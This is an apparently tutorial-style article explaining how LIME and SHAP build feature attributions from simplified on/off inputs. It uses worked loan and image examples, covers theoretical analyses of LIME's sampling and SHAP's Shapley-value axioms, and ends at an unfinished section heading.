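# LIME and SHAP: how simplified inputs shape their explanations and limit their fidelity

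## What are LIME and SHAP, and why do they simplify the input?

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explain individual predictions of a machine-learning model. Both give each part of the input, such as a word in a review, a patch of a photograph or a column in a loan application, a score that is positive if the part counts towards the prediction and negative if it counts against it. Neither method needs access to the model's inner workings, only to its outputs on altered versions of the input.

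SHAP is based on a method from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for fairly dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among participants who contributed unequally. According to the textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, the idea of using Shapley's values to explain single predictions came from Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*. They used random sampling to keep the computation manageable, and in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (2014) they presented a method for any type of classification or regression model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, which took a different approach, imitating the complicated model with a simple one near a single input. Lundberg and Lee (2017),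 in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, then showed that six methods, including LIME and the Shapley-based ones, produce explanations of the same mathematical form, and proposed SHAP as the common standard. SHAP has since become routine in some industries. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority, SHAP (64%) was the second most popular explanation method, after general rankings of feature importance (72%).

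### Explaining a refused loan

In an invented example, a bank's model scores each application form from 0 to 100 for how likely the applicant is to repay. The bank lends only to applicants who score at least 60. One applicant earns £24,000 a year, owes £12,000 and has held their current job for one year. The model gives them 44, and they want to know why.

If the model were a short formula, the bank could show the formula, since a simple model is its own best explanation, according to Lundberg and Lee. A complex model needs a simpler stand-in, and financial firms often use complex models. The most common type in the Bank of England survey was gradient boosting, which typically adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. A person can't work out the reason for a score by reading hundreds of trees, and a firm that bought its model from a supplier may not have them. The firm can still query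 the model by changing the form, submitting it again and noting the new score. Ribeiro and colleagues made relying only on such queries a design principle, because a method that treats the model as a black box works for any model, including types not yet invented.

The model is *f*, and *x* is the input whose prediction needs explaining. A *feature* is a variable the model receives, here income, debt or years in the job. A *local explanation* accounts for the single prediction f(x), whereas a global one describes the model's behaviour across a whole dataset. An *attribution* is the score that an explanation gives to one part of the input. Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that this format is narrow, since explanations can also consist of rules, similar past cases, or changes that would have reversed the decision. Attributions are quick to read, though.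 In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu. Sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor can compare that short list with what doctors already know about flu.

### Why the raw input will not do

An applicant understands income and debt, but many other models use inputs that mean little to people. An image classifier receives three colour values for every pixel, and a text classifier may receive word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that encode how words are used. A person would learn nothing from a score for the red value of one pixel or for one coordinate of an embedding. Ribeiro and colleagues also point out that when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no user can take in the reason for it, even if they can inspect every weight. They concluded that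 an explanation may have to use different variables from the model's.

Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, describe the replacement as a translation from the model's language into concepts that people can relate to. Images and text need this translation, while tables often do not because their columns tend to be readable already. It can still help with tables, since "high sugar content" is closer to how people think than "70 grams per 100 grams of product".

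LIME and SHAP translate the input into a row of on/off switches. Each switch controls one part of the input, called a *unit*, which can be a word, a patch of neighbouring pixels, a column, or a range of values within a column. A *simplified input* is a list of zeros and ones, where 1 keeps a unit as it was and 0 removes it. x' is the list for the input being explained, usually all ones, and z' is any other list.

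The model cannot take such a list as input, so a rule called the *mapping*, h_x, first converts each setting back into an ordinary input. The subscript shows that the rule is specific to the input x. The mapping restores the original content for every switch at 1 and inserts an *off value* for every switch at 0. Text classifiers can usually process a sentence with a word missing, but most models for images and tables cannot process an input with a missing part, as Sokol and Flach note. They need a replacement, such as a grey patch or an average income.

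van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, gives a small example. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 numbers in it. Cut it into quarters, number them from the top left to the bottom right, and let black be the off value. The setting (0, 1, 1, 0) then produces an image with the top right and bottom left quarters intact and the other two blacked out. Four switches allow 16 settings. With M switches there are 2^M, so the eleven segments into which Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, divide a photograph of a dog allow 2,048. One switch per pixel would allow 2 to the power of 65,536. Simplification therefore makes the explanation readable and also shrinks the number of cases that a method would have to try.

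### A weighted sum of switches

Both methods summarise the model's outputs with a *surrogate*, g, a simple model that imitates the original. Lundberg and Lee define the family to which LIME and SHAP belong by the form of this surrogate:

g(z') = φ0 + Σ φi z'i

The sum runs over the M switches. Each z'i is 0 or 1, each φi is the attribution of unit i, and φ0 is a base value, the surrogate's output when every switch is off. Turning on switch i always adds φi, regardless of the other switches. For settings z' close to x', g(z') should approximate f(h_x(z')). This means that when only a little of the input is removed, φ0 plus the scores of the remaining units should roughly equal the model's output.

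In the loan example, each of the three columns has a switch, and the off values are those of a typical successful applicant: an income of £35,000, a debt of £4,000 and six years in the job. The three switches have eight possible combined settings. For each setting, the table lists an invented model output next to the output of a surrogate with a base value of 80 and attributions of −12 for income, −20 for debt and −4 for the job.

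| Income | Debt | Job | Model: f(h_x(z')) | Surrogate: g(z') |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 74 | 68 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 66 | 60 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 76 | 76 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 48 | 48 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 70 | 64 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 62 | 56 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 44 | 44 |

The last row is the real application, where the scores add up exactly (80 − 12 − 20 − 4 = 44). In four other rows the surrogate is 6 points too low, because the model penalises a low income much more heavily when the debt is also high. A sum in which every switch has a fixed effect cannot represent that.

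A surrogate's *fidelity* is how closely its outputs match the model's. It depends on which inputs are compared, so those must be specified. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) includes this choice in its general definition, which measures the gap between surrogate and system on a chosen collection of queries. The loan surrogate matches the model on the last row but disagrees with it on four of the eight rows.

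### What no setting of the switches can reach

LIME fits its weights by regression, while SHAP computes them with Shapley's formula. Both use the composed function f(h_x(z')), which takes a setting of the switches and returns a number. With M switches, this function has at most 2^M different inputs, however complex the model f is. Van Batenburg notes that SHAP's scores therefore do not depend on how f behaves at inputs that the mapping h_x never produces. The same is true of LIME, whose regression uses a sample of the same settings. A better way of computing the weights would not recover this missing information about f.

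Suppose one lending model lowers the score steadily as debt rises from £4,000 to £12,000, while another takes off the whole penalty at once when debt passes £10,000. The two can give the same scores in all eight rows of the table, since every row has a debt of either £4,000 or £12,000. SHAP would then give them identical explanations, including the same score of −20 for debt. Yet an applicant who paid off £2,500 of a £12,000 debt before reapplying would regain only part of the penalty under the first model and all of it under the second.

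When they introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues gave the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". LIME can grey out any combination of patches, but the patches it keeps are still sepia, so the presence or absence of patches cannot explain this model. LIME would still return a score for every patch, and a user who looked only at the highlighted patches might conclude that a car or a hat had produced the label.

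Fidelity is therefore different from *faithfulness*, which here means that an explanation correctly represents what the model's output depends on. Many papers use the two words interchangeably. A surrogate could match the retro model on every greyed-out version of the photograph, and so have perfect fidelity on those inputs, without showing that colour tone was the reason for the model's output.

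Lundberg and Lee note that x' may contain less information than x, even though h_x turns x' back into x exactly. This is possible because the mapping h_x stores the picture itself. For a photograph with eleven segments, x' is a row of eleven ones, and it would be the same row for any other photograph with eleven segments. A score of 0.4 for the third segment therefore only has meaning in relation to the photograph, how it was divided into segments and what was used to fill the gaps.

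The composed function f(h_x(z')) is sometimes an average. SHAP defines it as the model's expected output over many possible values of the removed features, so the model has to process far more than 2^M inputs. In LIME, a switch for a numerical column can likewise stand for a range of values, so one setting covers many different inputs. Averaging lets more inputs influence the scores, but each setting still contributes a single expected value, and opposite effects within one setting can cancel out.

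### Three choices behind every score

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, sort 26 explanation methods by how they remove features, what model behaviour they examine and how they summarise each feature's influence. LIME and SHAP both examine the prediction itself, so within this scheme they differ only in removal and summary. The scheme takes the features as given, but *bLIMEy* (2019), a framework for building LIME-like explainers from interchangeable parts, treats the translation into human-readable units as a separate step. Somebody must therefore choose the units, the off values, and how to condense the model's outputs into scores. Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of such assumptions and that scores are meaningful only relative to them. The loan example supports this, since changing any one of the three choices changes the explanation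 even though the model stays the same.

The choice of units affects fidelity. If income and debt share a single switch, the scores become −32 for the pair and −4 for the job, and the surrogate's fidelity rises from mediocre to perfect, since it matches the model in all four remaining settings. But the explanation no longer separates income from debt, the two things the applicant most wants to tell apart.

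The off values determine what the applicant is compared with, so the same debt can have different scores that are both correct. Compared with a successful applicant's £4,000 debt, this applicant's debt takes off 20 points. If the bank took its off value from refused applicants instead, and they typically owed £12,000, switching the debt off would change nothing and its score would be zero.

Condensing matters because low income and high debt together lower the model's output by 12 points more than the sum of their separate effects. The attributions in the table follow Shapley's formula, which splits those 12 points equally between the two. A simpler method would start from the real application and switch off one unit at a time. It would give −18 for income, −26 for debt and −4 for the job. These add up to −48, although the gap between this applicant and the typical successful one is only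 36 points, because the method counts the extra 12 points under both income and debt.

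## How does LIME build an explanation, and how local is it?

LIME finds its scores by regression. It creates a few thousand altered versions of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a weighted sum of switches to the results. Versions closer to the original count for more in the fit, which is why the method is called "local". A complicated model may behave almost like a simple one near a single case, just as a curve looks nearly straight over a short enough stretch. How local the explanation is depends on how LIME samples and how it measures closeness, and its standard settings are less local than the name implies.

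### The algorithm

The procedure of Ribeiro and colleagues has six steps:

1. Choose the units, such as the distinct words of a text, and give each one a switch.
2. Draw many random settings z' of the switches.
3. Use the mapping to turn each setting into an input z.
4. Query the model and record its output f(z).
5. Weight each sample by how close it is to the original input.
6. Fit the surrogate g to the recorded outputs, so that errors on heavily weighted samples cost more.

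The coefficients of g are the attributions. Formally, LIME looks within a family of simple models for the g that minimises

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

Here L measures how badly g imitates the model near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. When g is a weighted sum, the error is

L = Σ π_x(z) (f(z) − g(z'))²

The sum runs over the samples, and each sample has the weight

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

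D is a distance between the sample and the original input. The function π_x is the *kernel*, and σ is its width, or *bandwidth*. The weight is 1 for a sample identical to the original, 0.37 at a distance of σ, and about 0.0001 at 3σ. If the kernel is wide, all samples count almost equally and the surrogate describes the model's average behaviour, whereas only a few samples count if it is narrow.

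In the original version, Ω keeps the explanation short by allowing at most K non-zero coefficients. Finding the best K units exactly would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues select them with the lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, and then refit those units by ordinary least squares. The documentation of the LIME software package instead lists ridge regression as the default. Ridge regression adds λ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the error, which pulls every coefficient towards zero without removing any. The package can still select features before this fit. If the user asks for six or fewer, it adds them one at a time. Otherwise, it keeps those with the largest weights.

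Querying the model takes up most of LIME's running time. On a laptop in 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed less than three seconds to explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees using 5,000 samples. Explaining a prediction from Inception, a large image network, took about ten minutes.

### Samples of text and images

For text, each distinct word has one switch, so if "good" occurs ten times in a review, switching it off deletes all ten. LIME first picks how many distinct words to delete, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, and then picks which ones. The package measures closeness by the cosine distance between the sample's switches and a row of ones, which represents the original text. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, point out that this distance depends only on the share of distinct words deleted. At the default width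 of 0.25, a sample's weight is 0.98 if it has lost a tenth of them, 0.50 if it has lost half, and 0.02 if it has lost nine tenths.

LIME's explanations can expose flaws that a model's accuracy hides. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of the test posts correctly. For one post, LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset.

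*What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the package's defaults for images. The quickshift algorithm groups pixels of similar colour into patches. In each sample, LIME switches each patch on or off independently with equal probability, and fills each switched-off patch with its average colour. It draws 1,000 samples and uses the same kernel as for text.

LIME decides by coin toss whether to keep each patch, so very few of its altered pictures resemble the original. Quickshift produced about 60 patches per image in Garreau and Mardaoui's experiments, and with that many, nearly every sample loses about half of them. Only about one run in fifteen would contain any altered picture with at least three quarters of its patches intact. The kernel cannot make up for this, because it can only reweight the samples that LIME has drawn.

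### Samples of tables

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed LIME for text and images, and the package added a version for tables. By default, this version divides every numerical column at the quartiles of the training data, giving four bins with a quarter of the rows in each. To make each sample (5,000 by default), it picks a bin at random for each column, then draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges. It treats the columns independently, so a sample can combine values that never occur together in real data. A switch is 1 if the sampled value falls in the same bin as the explained case's value, and 0 otherwise.

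Suppose the quartile boundaries for debt in the loan example are £2,000, £5,000 and £10,000, so the applicant's £12,000 is in the top bin. The debt switch is on for samples with debts of £11,000 and £30,000, and off for a sample with £9,900. There is no single off value, since "off" covers the other three bins. The score therefore applies to the statement "debt is over £10,000", not to the figure of £12,000.

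The distance depends on the number of columns in which the sample and the case fall in different bins. If that number is k, the weight is exp(−k / 2σ²), where σ is the kernel width. (The 2 comes from a square root in the package's kernel.) For a table with d columns, the default width is 0.75√d, according to the documentation and *lime tabular*, a copy of the source code. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) gives a slightly wider default, √(0.75d), but proves its main results for any width.

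With the package's kernel width, a sample that shares no bin with the explained case still has a weight of 0.41, however many columns the table has. Close samples are also rare. With ten columns, a random sample matches the case's bin in every column about once in a million draws. A run of 5,000 will usually contain no such sample except the case itself, which the package always includes. Default LIME for tables therefore fits its explanation almost entirely to inputs spread over the whole range of the training data.

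### What a score in a table means

Garreau and von Luxburg worked out what the default version for tables computes. They proved that, as the number of samples grows, the coefficients settle on fixed values, for which they give an exact formula. The theorem holds for any model with bounded outputs, provided that the explained case lies within the range of the training data. It leaves out the ridge penalty, which is negligible at the default settings because λ is only 1 and there are 5,000 samples. For a very wide kernel, the coefficient of column j becomes

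β_j = p/(p − 1) × (E[f | same bin in column j] − E[f])

Here p is the number of bins per column, and E is the average over LIME's own samples. The factor p/(p − 1) turns the difference from the overall average into the difference between the averages for samples inside and outside the case's bin.

For example, suppose f(x) = x and the data has a single column whose four bins have average values of 10, 20, 30 and 60. The overall average is 30, and p/(p − 1) is 4/3.

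| Bin of the explained case | Average output in the bin | Calculation | LIME coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 4/3 × (10 − 30) | −26.7 |
| Second | 20 | 4/3 × (20 − 30) | −13.3 |
| Third | 30 | 4/3 × (30 − 30) | 0 |
| Fourth | 60 | 4/3 × (60 − 30) | +40 |

This model uses only x, and raising x by one unit always raises the output by one unit. The four coefficients still differ in size and even in sign, because each measures how the average output in its bin differs from the average output in the other three. Cases in the first bin have outputs 26.7 lower on average than the rest, but a user who took −26.7 to mean that a higher x would lower the prediction would be wrong. For a case in the third bin, a user might wrongly conclude that x plays no role.

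Narrowing the kernel would not change these four numbers, since Garreau and von Luxburg proved that for linear models the formula does not depend on the kernel's width. The choice of bins does matter, and in one of their experiments going from four bins to five reduced every coefficient to nearly zero.

Two cases in the same bins also have the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. Suppose the fourth bin in the example runs from 40 to 100. LIME then gives +40 to both x = 45 and x = 90, and the surrogate's output is 60 in both cases. LIME therefore lacks local accuracy, the property that the scores plus a base value exactly equal the prediction. But two nearly identical cases on either side of a bin boundary can have very different explanations. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that this may account for some of the instability that other researchers observed in LIME.

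When a table has several columns, LIME can give a high score to a column that has no effect near the case being explained. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a decision tree on two columns so that its output was flat except for one bump. They then used LIME to explain cases that were far from the bump but shared its bin in the first column. Slightly changing the first column would not have changed the output for these cases, but LIME still gave the column a high score. This happens because LIME counts the columns in which the bins differ and ignores how far apart the values are. Garreau and von Luxburg note that cases line up with a distant bump in this way less often in tables with many columns, so the effect should be weaker there.

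### When the width of the kernel matters

The first mathematical analysis of LIME, Garreau and von Luxburg's *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), covered a simplified version for tables. This version drew samples from a single bell curve and weighted each one by its actual distance from the case. They tested it on the model f(x) = 10x1 − 10x2, which received ten columns but used only the first two, with equal and opposite effects. With 10,000 samples and a bandwidth of 1, however, the coefficients were about 11.4 for the first column and −4.1 for the second. At a bandwidth of 0.53, the second coefficient vanished but the first did not.

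Their formula for linear models explains both results. It takes the weighted average of a column's values inside the case's bin, subtracts the weighted average outside it, and multiplies the difference by the column's slope to get the coefficient. The difference depends on where the case lies relative to the bin and to the rest of the data, so two columns with equally steep slopes can have very different coefficients. Changing the bandwidth shifts both averages, and at 0.53 they were equal for the second column. Garreau and von Luxburg concluded that users should not read too much into the size of LIME's coefficients.

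In the default version, this way of losing a column cannot occur with a linear model. For that column, the weights of all samples outside the bin shrink by the same factor, so the bandwidth does not change the gap. The bandwidth still matters with non-linear models. For a model that Garreau and von Luxburg trained on wine data, one of the default version's coefficients changed sign as they increased the bandwidth. They know of no principled way to choose it.

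More samples do not remove the surrogate's error either; they only make the estimate of its output more precise. The surrogate uses only whether each value is inside the case's bin, so as the sample grows, its output at the explained case approaches the model's output at a weighted average point of that bin. A gap remains unless the case lies at that point or the errors in different columns cancel. When Garreau and von Luxburg repeated the experiment 100 times, the errors clustered around the non-zero value that their formula predicts.

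A narrower kernel would move the average point towards the case, but if only samples very close to the case have any weight, nearly all of them fall in the case's own bins. Their switches are then all 1, so the regression has almost nothing to compare them with.

LIME also has several strengths, according to the analyses. If a model ignores a column, the column's coefficient approaches zero as the number of samples grows, which Garreau and von Luxburg proved for the default version with any bounded model. With enough samples, the explanation stops changing from one run to the next. The explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations, so the results for single trees carry over to forests. A small change to the model causes only a small change in the explanation.

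For linear models, each LIME coefficient is proportional to the column's slope, but the constant of proportionality depends on the bin and can be negative or zero. This is why a slope of 1 produced coefficients of −26.7, −13.3, 0 and +40.

### The same analysis for text and images

LIME does not use bins for text, and its results there are more reassuring. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that for a model that only checks whether one word is present, LIME gives that word a score of 1 and all others 0. They also tested LIME on a small decision tree that outputs 1 if a review contains "food" or contains both "about" and "everything". In 100 runs on a restaurant review with 35 distinct words, those three words had high scores and the others had scores near zero.

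They also studied linear models that read text as TF-IDF values, which are high for words that are frequent in one document and rare in the rest of the collection. For these models, LIME's score for a word is roughly 1.36 times the product of the word's coefficient and its TF-IDF value. The derivation assumes a very wide kernel, but the formula also matched experiments at the default width. An unsuitable width can still distort an explanation. In another experiment, the word "came" counted against a prediction at a width of about 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2.

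For images, Garreau and Mardaoui found a formula of the same form as the one for tables. With a very wide kernel, a patch's coefficient is

β_j = 2 × (E[f | patch j is on] − E[f])

A patch has two states, whereas a quartile column has four bins, so p/(p − 1) becomes 2. The score again compares the model's average output when the patch is shown with its average output when the patch is hidden, while all the other patches switch on and off at random.

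Garreau and Mardaoui then considered a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright, and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies within one patch, LIME correctly gives that patch a coefficient of 1 and the others 0. If the shape stretches over p patches, each of them gets a coefficient of about 1/2^(p−1), even if it contains only a sliver of the shape. LIME thus identifies the right patches, but their coefficients shrink quickly as p grows. With four patches, each coefficient is about 1/8, and the surrogate's output for the original image, including the intercept, is only 0.31, compared with the detector's 1. The coefficients are small because the detector responds only when all four patches are visible, which happens in one sample in sixteen.

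For a linear image model, a patch's score is the sum of each pixel's coefficient times the difference between the pixel and its replacement. As with tables, the score does not depend on the bandwidth. Garreau and Mardaoui used this result to connect LIME with integrated gradients, a method that needs access to the model's slopes and averages them along a straight path from a blank or altered image to the original. For each of 1,000 small images, they compared the five highest-scoring patches under the two methods using the Jaccard index, the number of patches in both lists divided by the number in either. The index was 0.99 for a very simple network and 0.71 for a deeper one. For three large networks on more realistic photographs, it ranged from 0.35 to 0.43, compared with about 0.05 for random choice. This suggests that LIME's scores for smooth models reflect the model's behaviour along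 the whole path from the altered image to the original, not only its slope at the original.

### GLIME and the problem of distant samples

Tan, Tian and Li (2023) found in *GLIME* that the weighting can make LIME less robust to sampling noise, although Ribeiro and colleagues had expected it to make LIME fairly robust. When Tan and colleagues ran LIME on the same photograph with two different random seeds and 16,384 samples each time, the Jaccard index between the explanations was below 0.4.

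They trace the instability to tiny weights. Their formula uses a width of 0.25 and the squared distance between the switches and a row of ones, which equals the number of patches switched off. For an image with 20 patches, a sample with half of them off has a weight of about 10^−70. Even a sample with one patch off has a weight of only about 10^−7, and just two samples in 100,000 have at most one patch off. The weighted errors add up to almost nothing, so the ridge penalty dominates the fit and pushes all the coefficients towards zero. In their experiments, removing the weights improved stability more than removing the penalty, which helped only slightly because a regression with almost no effective data is unstable anyway.

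The size of this effect depends on how LIME measures distance. The package documentation lists cosine distance as the default for images. With that measure and the same width of 0.25, a sample with half its patches off gets a weight of about 0.50. The penalty then has little influence, but the surrogate mostly describes heavily altered pictures. Under either measure, LIME has few nearby samples to learn from. Tan and colleagues found that on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the typical distance between a sample and the original was about 0.7 times the length of the original's pixel vector, roughly the distance produced by blacking out half of an evenly lit picture.

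GLIME addresses this problem by drawing samples that are already close to the original input. One version, GLIME-Binomial, switches each patch on with a high probability and weights all samples equally. With unlimited samples it would produce the same explanation as LIME, but it needs far fewer samples to produce a stable one. At a width of 0.25, Tan and colleagues obtained stable explanations from 200 to 400 samples, while LIME's Jaccard index was only about 0.4 with more than 2,000.

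But stability alone is weak evidence of a better explanation. According to the paper's formula, the probability of switching off any given patch at that width is about one in nine million, so a few hundred samples would almost certainly all be copies of the original picture. A regression on identical inputs is perfectly stable, but it gives no information about which patches matter. The gain is more meaningful at larger widths, where the samples do vary and GLIME-Binomial still needed fewer samples than LIME.

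Another version, GLIME-Gauss, abandons the switches and adds small random changes directly to the original input. This makes it properly local and removes the need for an off value, but its scores then describe the effect of small adjustments rather than the effect of hiding a patch.

Tan and colleagues measured local fidelity by R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. LIME's R² was close to zero at widths of 0.25 and 0.5, and the GLIME versions had higher values throughout. However, each method's R² refers to its own samples, and a linear surrogate should fit a small neighbourhood more easily than a large one. They also ran two tests, each with ten participants, in which people rated the explanations from 1 to 5. For correct predictions, participants rated how well the explanations matched their own intuition, and the averages were 2.96 for LIME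 and 3.37 for GLIME. For incorrect predictions, they rated how well the explanations helped them understand the error, and the gap was wider, at 2.33 against 3.42. These ratings do not show whether the highlighted patches caused the predictions.

### Repairs since GLIME

Later work continues to change where the samples come from. *ABLE* (2025) observes that the quality of a local surrogate depends largely on the quality of its samples, and lists GLIME, CALIME and US-LIME among the methods that try to improve them. It builds its own local model from adversarial pairs. Adversarial examples are slightly altered inputs that change the model's prediction, so they can show where a decision boundary runs near the case, while random switch settings may never come close to that boundary.

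Other proposals replace the linear surrogate. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) aims for higher fidelity by doing so, and earlier examples include QLIME, which fits a quadratic surrogate, and Sokol and Flach's LIMEtree. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses neural decision trees as the surrogate. A tree can represent combinations that a sum cannot, such as the extra penalty in the loan example for having both a low income and a high debt. Ribeiro and colleagues had already warned that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a model is strongly non-linear even close to the case, and suggested showing users an estimate of the fit. For each explanation, the package calculates R² and the surrogate's prediction for the original input, so users can check for a poor fit.

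*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* assesses surrogates on their fidelity around the case, their stability and their regularity. Stability is how little the explanation changes when LIME redraws its samples, and regularity is the average similarity between a case's explanation and those of its neighbours. Default LIME for tables can score well on regularity simply because all neighbours in the same bins get the same explanation, whatever the model does between them.

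A more flexible surrogate also cannot recover information that the switches leave out. In the example with f(x) = x, the model's average output is 30 both inside and outside the third bin. A tree fitted to the same quartile switch would therefore output 30 everywhere, and x would still appear to have no effect.

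## How does SHAP build an explanation, and what do its axioms guarantee?

SHAP sets the surrogate's weights differently from LIME. It starts from properties that the weights should have and uses the only formula that satisfies them all. That formula needs a model output for every on/off combination of the simplified inputs, so most users estimate the weights instead.

### Averaging over every order

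A *coalition*, S, is a set of units that are on together. The notation f_x(S) is short for the model's output f(h_x(z')) when only the switches in S are on. Take an input with two units and these outputs:

| Units on | Model output f_x | Weight in a LIME-style fit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 1/4 |
| Unit 1 | 0.5 | 1/2 |
| Unit 2 | 0.3 | 1/2 |
| Both | 0.9 | 1 |

Together the units raise the output by 0.7, from 0.2 to 0.9. The amount each unit adds depends on which comes on first. If unit 1 comes on first, it adds 0.3, and unit 2 then adds 0.4. If unit 2 comes on first, it adds 0.1, and unit 1 then adds 0.6. These changes are *marginal contributions*. A unit's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all possible orders, which is 0.45 for unit 1 and 0.25 for unit 2.

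With M units there are M! orders (M × (M − 1) × ... × 1), but many of them involve the same comparison. Unit i completes the coalition S whenever the other |S| − 1 members come on before it and the remaining M − |S| units come on after it. This happens in (|S| − 1)!(M − |S|)! orders, so the average is

φi = Σ (|S| − 1)!(M − |S|)! / M! × [f_x(S) − f_x(S without i)]

The sum runs over all coalitions S that contain unit i. The base value φ0 is f_x with every switch off. In the loan example, the applicant's debt lowers the score by 14 points when income is at its typical value, and by 26 points when income is set to the applicant's low value. Each case occurs in half of the six orders, so debt's attribution is the average, −20.

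The formula in Lundberg and Lee's theorem has the same difference in brackets but different factorials, |S|!(M − |S| − 1)!. Those factorials are correct when S is the coalition before unit i joins, as in the equivalent version the paper gives a page earlier. With coalitions that already contain i, they produce the wrong weights, and the full coalition would need the factorial of −1, which is undefined. Van Batenburg's bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam gives an example in which the printed formula produces scores that add up to 1 instead of 2. The formula above follows the thesis.

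### What LIME would do with the same outputs

Suppose a LIME-style regression gives the full input a weight of 1 and halves the weight for each unit that is off, as in the last column of the table. Unit 1's coefficient is then a weighted average of its two marginal contributions. The pair of settings in which unit 2 is on has weights of 1 and 1/2, and the pair in which it is off has weights of 1/2 and 1/4, so the first pair counts twice as much:

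- Unit 1: 2/3 × 0.6 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.50
- Unit 2: 2/3 × 0.4 + 1/3 × 0.1 = 0.30

A regression with an intercept passes through the weighted averages of its data. Here the weighted average output is 1.35/2.25 = 0.6, and each switch is on for two thirds of the total weight. The intercept is therefore 0.6 − 2/3 × (0.50 + 0.30) = 0.067. For the explained input, the surrogate's output is 0.067 + 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.867, while the model's is 0.9.

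Both methods average the same marginal contributions, but the LIME-style fit gives more weight to those measured close to the full input, where the units reinforce each other most. Its scores therefore add up to 0.8, although the units raise the output by only 0.7.

### Three properties and a uniqueness theorem

Lundberg and Lee ask for three properties:

- *Local accuracy*, the exact match that LIME lacks: f(x) = φ0 + Σ φi x'i. In the example, 0.2 + 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.9.
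- *Missingness*: if x'i = 0, then φi = 0. This seldom matters, because x' is usually all ones. It would apply to a text classifier with a switch for every word in its vocabulary, where words that the text does not contain must score zero.
- *Consistency*: take two models, f and f'. If unit i's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large under f' as under f, then its score under f' must not be smaller.

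By their theorem, only one weighted sum of switches has all three properties, and its scores are the Shapley values. They conclude that any method of this form not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy, consistency or both. The LIME-style fit above violates local accuracy but satisfies consistency, because each coefficient averages marginal contributions with fixed positive weights.

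Local accuracy means a bank can explain the whole gap between an applicant's score and the base value. Consistency means that if the bank updates its model, and debt makes at least as much difference in the new model as in the old one whatever the other columns are set to, debt's SHAP value cannot fall.

For the one-column model f(x) = x from the previous section, LIME gave +40 to both x = 45 and x = 90 because they shared a bin. SHAP gives them different scores. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee derive the score wi(xi − E[xi]), which is the column's slope times the distance of its value from the average. With an average of 30, the scores are 15 and 60, and adding the base value of 30 gives the model's outputs, 45 and 90.

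### The missing symmetry axiom

The theorem as Lundberg and Lee state it lacks a condition called *symmetry*, which requires that two units that make the same difference to every coalition have equal scores. They relied on a 1985 result by the economist Peyton Young that assumes symmetry, but they left it out, arguing that consistency already implies it.

Van Batenburg disproves this with a model whose output is 3 with both units on, 1 with either one alone and 0 with neither. Switching off unit 1 first lowers the output from 3 to 1, so unit 1 scores 2. Switching off unit 2 next lowers it from 1 to 0, so unit 2 scores 1. The scores add up to 3, as local accuracy requires. Each score is a single marginal contribution, so it cannot fall when that unit's contributions rise, and a unit that is absent from the input gets zero. All three properties hold, yet the two units have different scores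 even though they are interchangeable. Shapley's formula gives each of them 1.5.

For the table above, this recipe gives unit 1 a score of 0.6 and unit 2 a score of 0.1, or 0.3 and 0.4 if unit 2 goes first. Any fixed weighted average of these two results also satisfies the three properties, so without symmetry unit 2 could have any score between 0.1 and 0.4.

Van Batenburg also finds that symmetry must be limited to units present in the explained input. Otherwise a present unit could be interchangeable with an absent one. Missingness would then force both scores to zero, and local accuracy would fail. With symmetry and consistency restricted in this way, van Batenburg proves that only the Shapley values satisfy all four properties.

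The counterexample comes from a bachelor's thesis, which has not had the scrutiny of a journal article, but it consists of four numbers and anyone can check it by hand. It also agrees with the older theory, since the standard list of properties that single out the Shapley value includes symmetry. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, trace that list back to Shapley himself. The correction leaves SHAP's scores unchanged, but justifying them now requires symmetry as an additional assumption. Someone who knows that one unit influences another might have a reason to credit them in a fixed order, and would then reject symmetry.

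### One solution for each mapping

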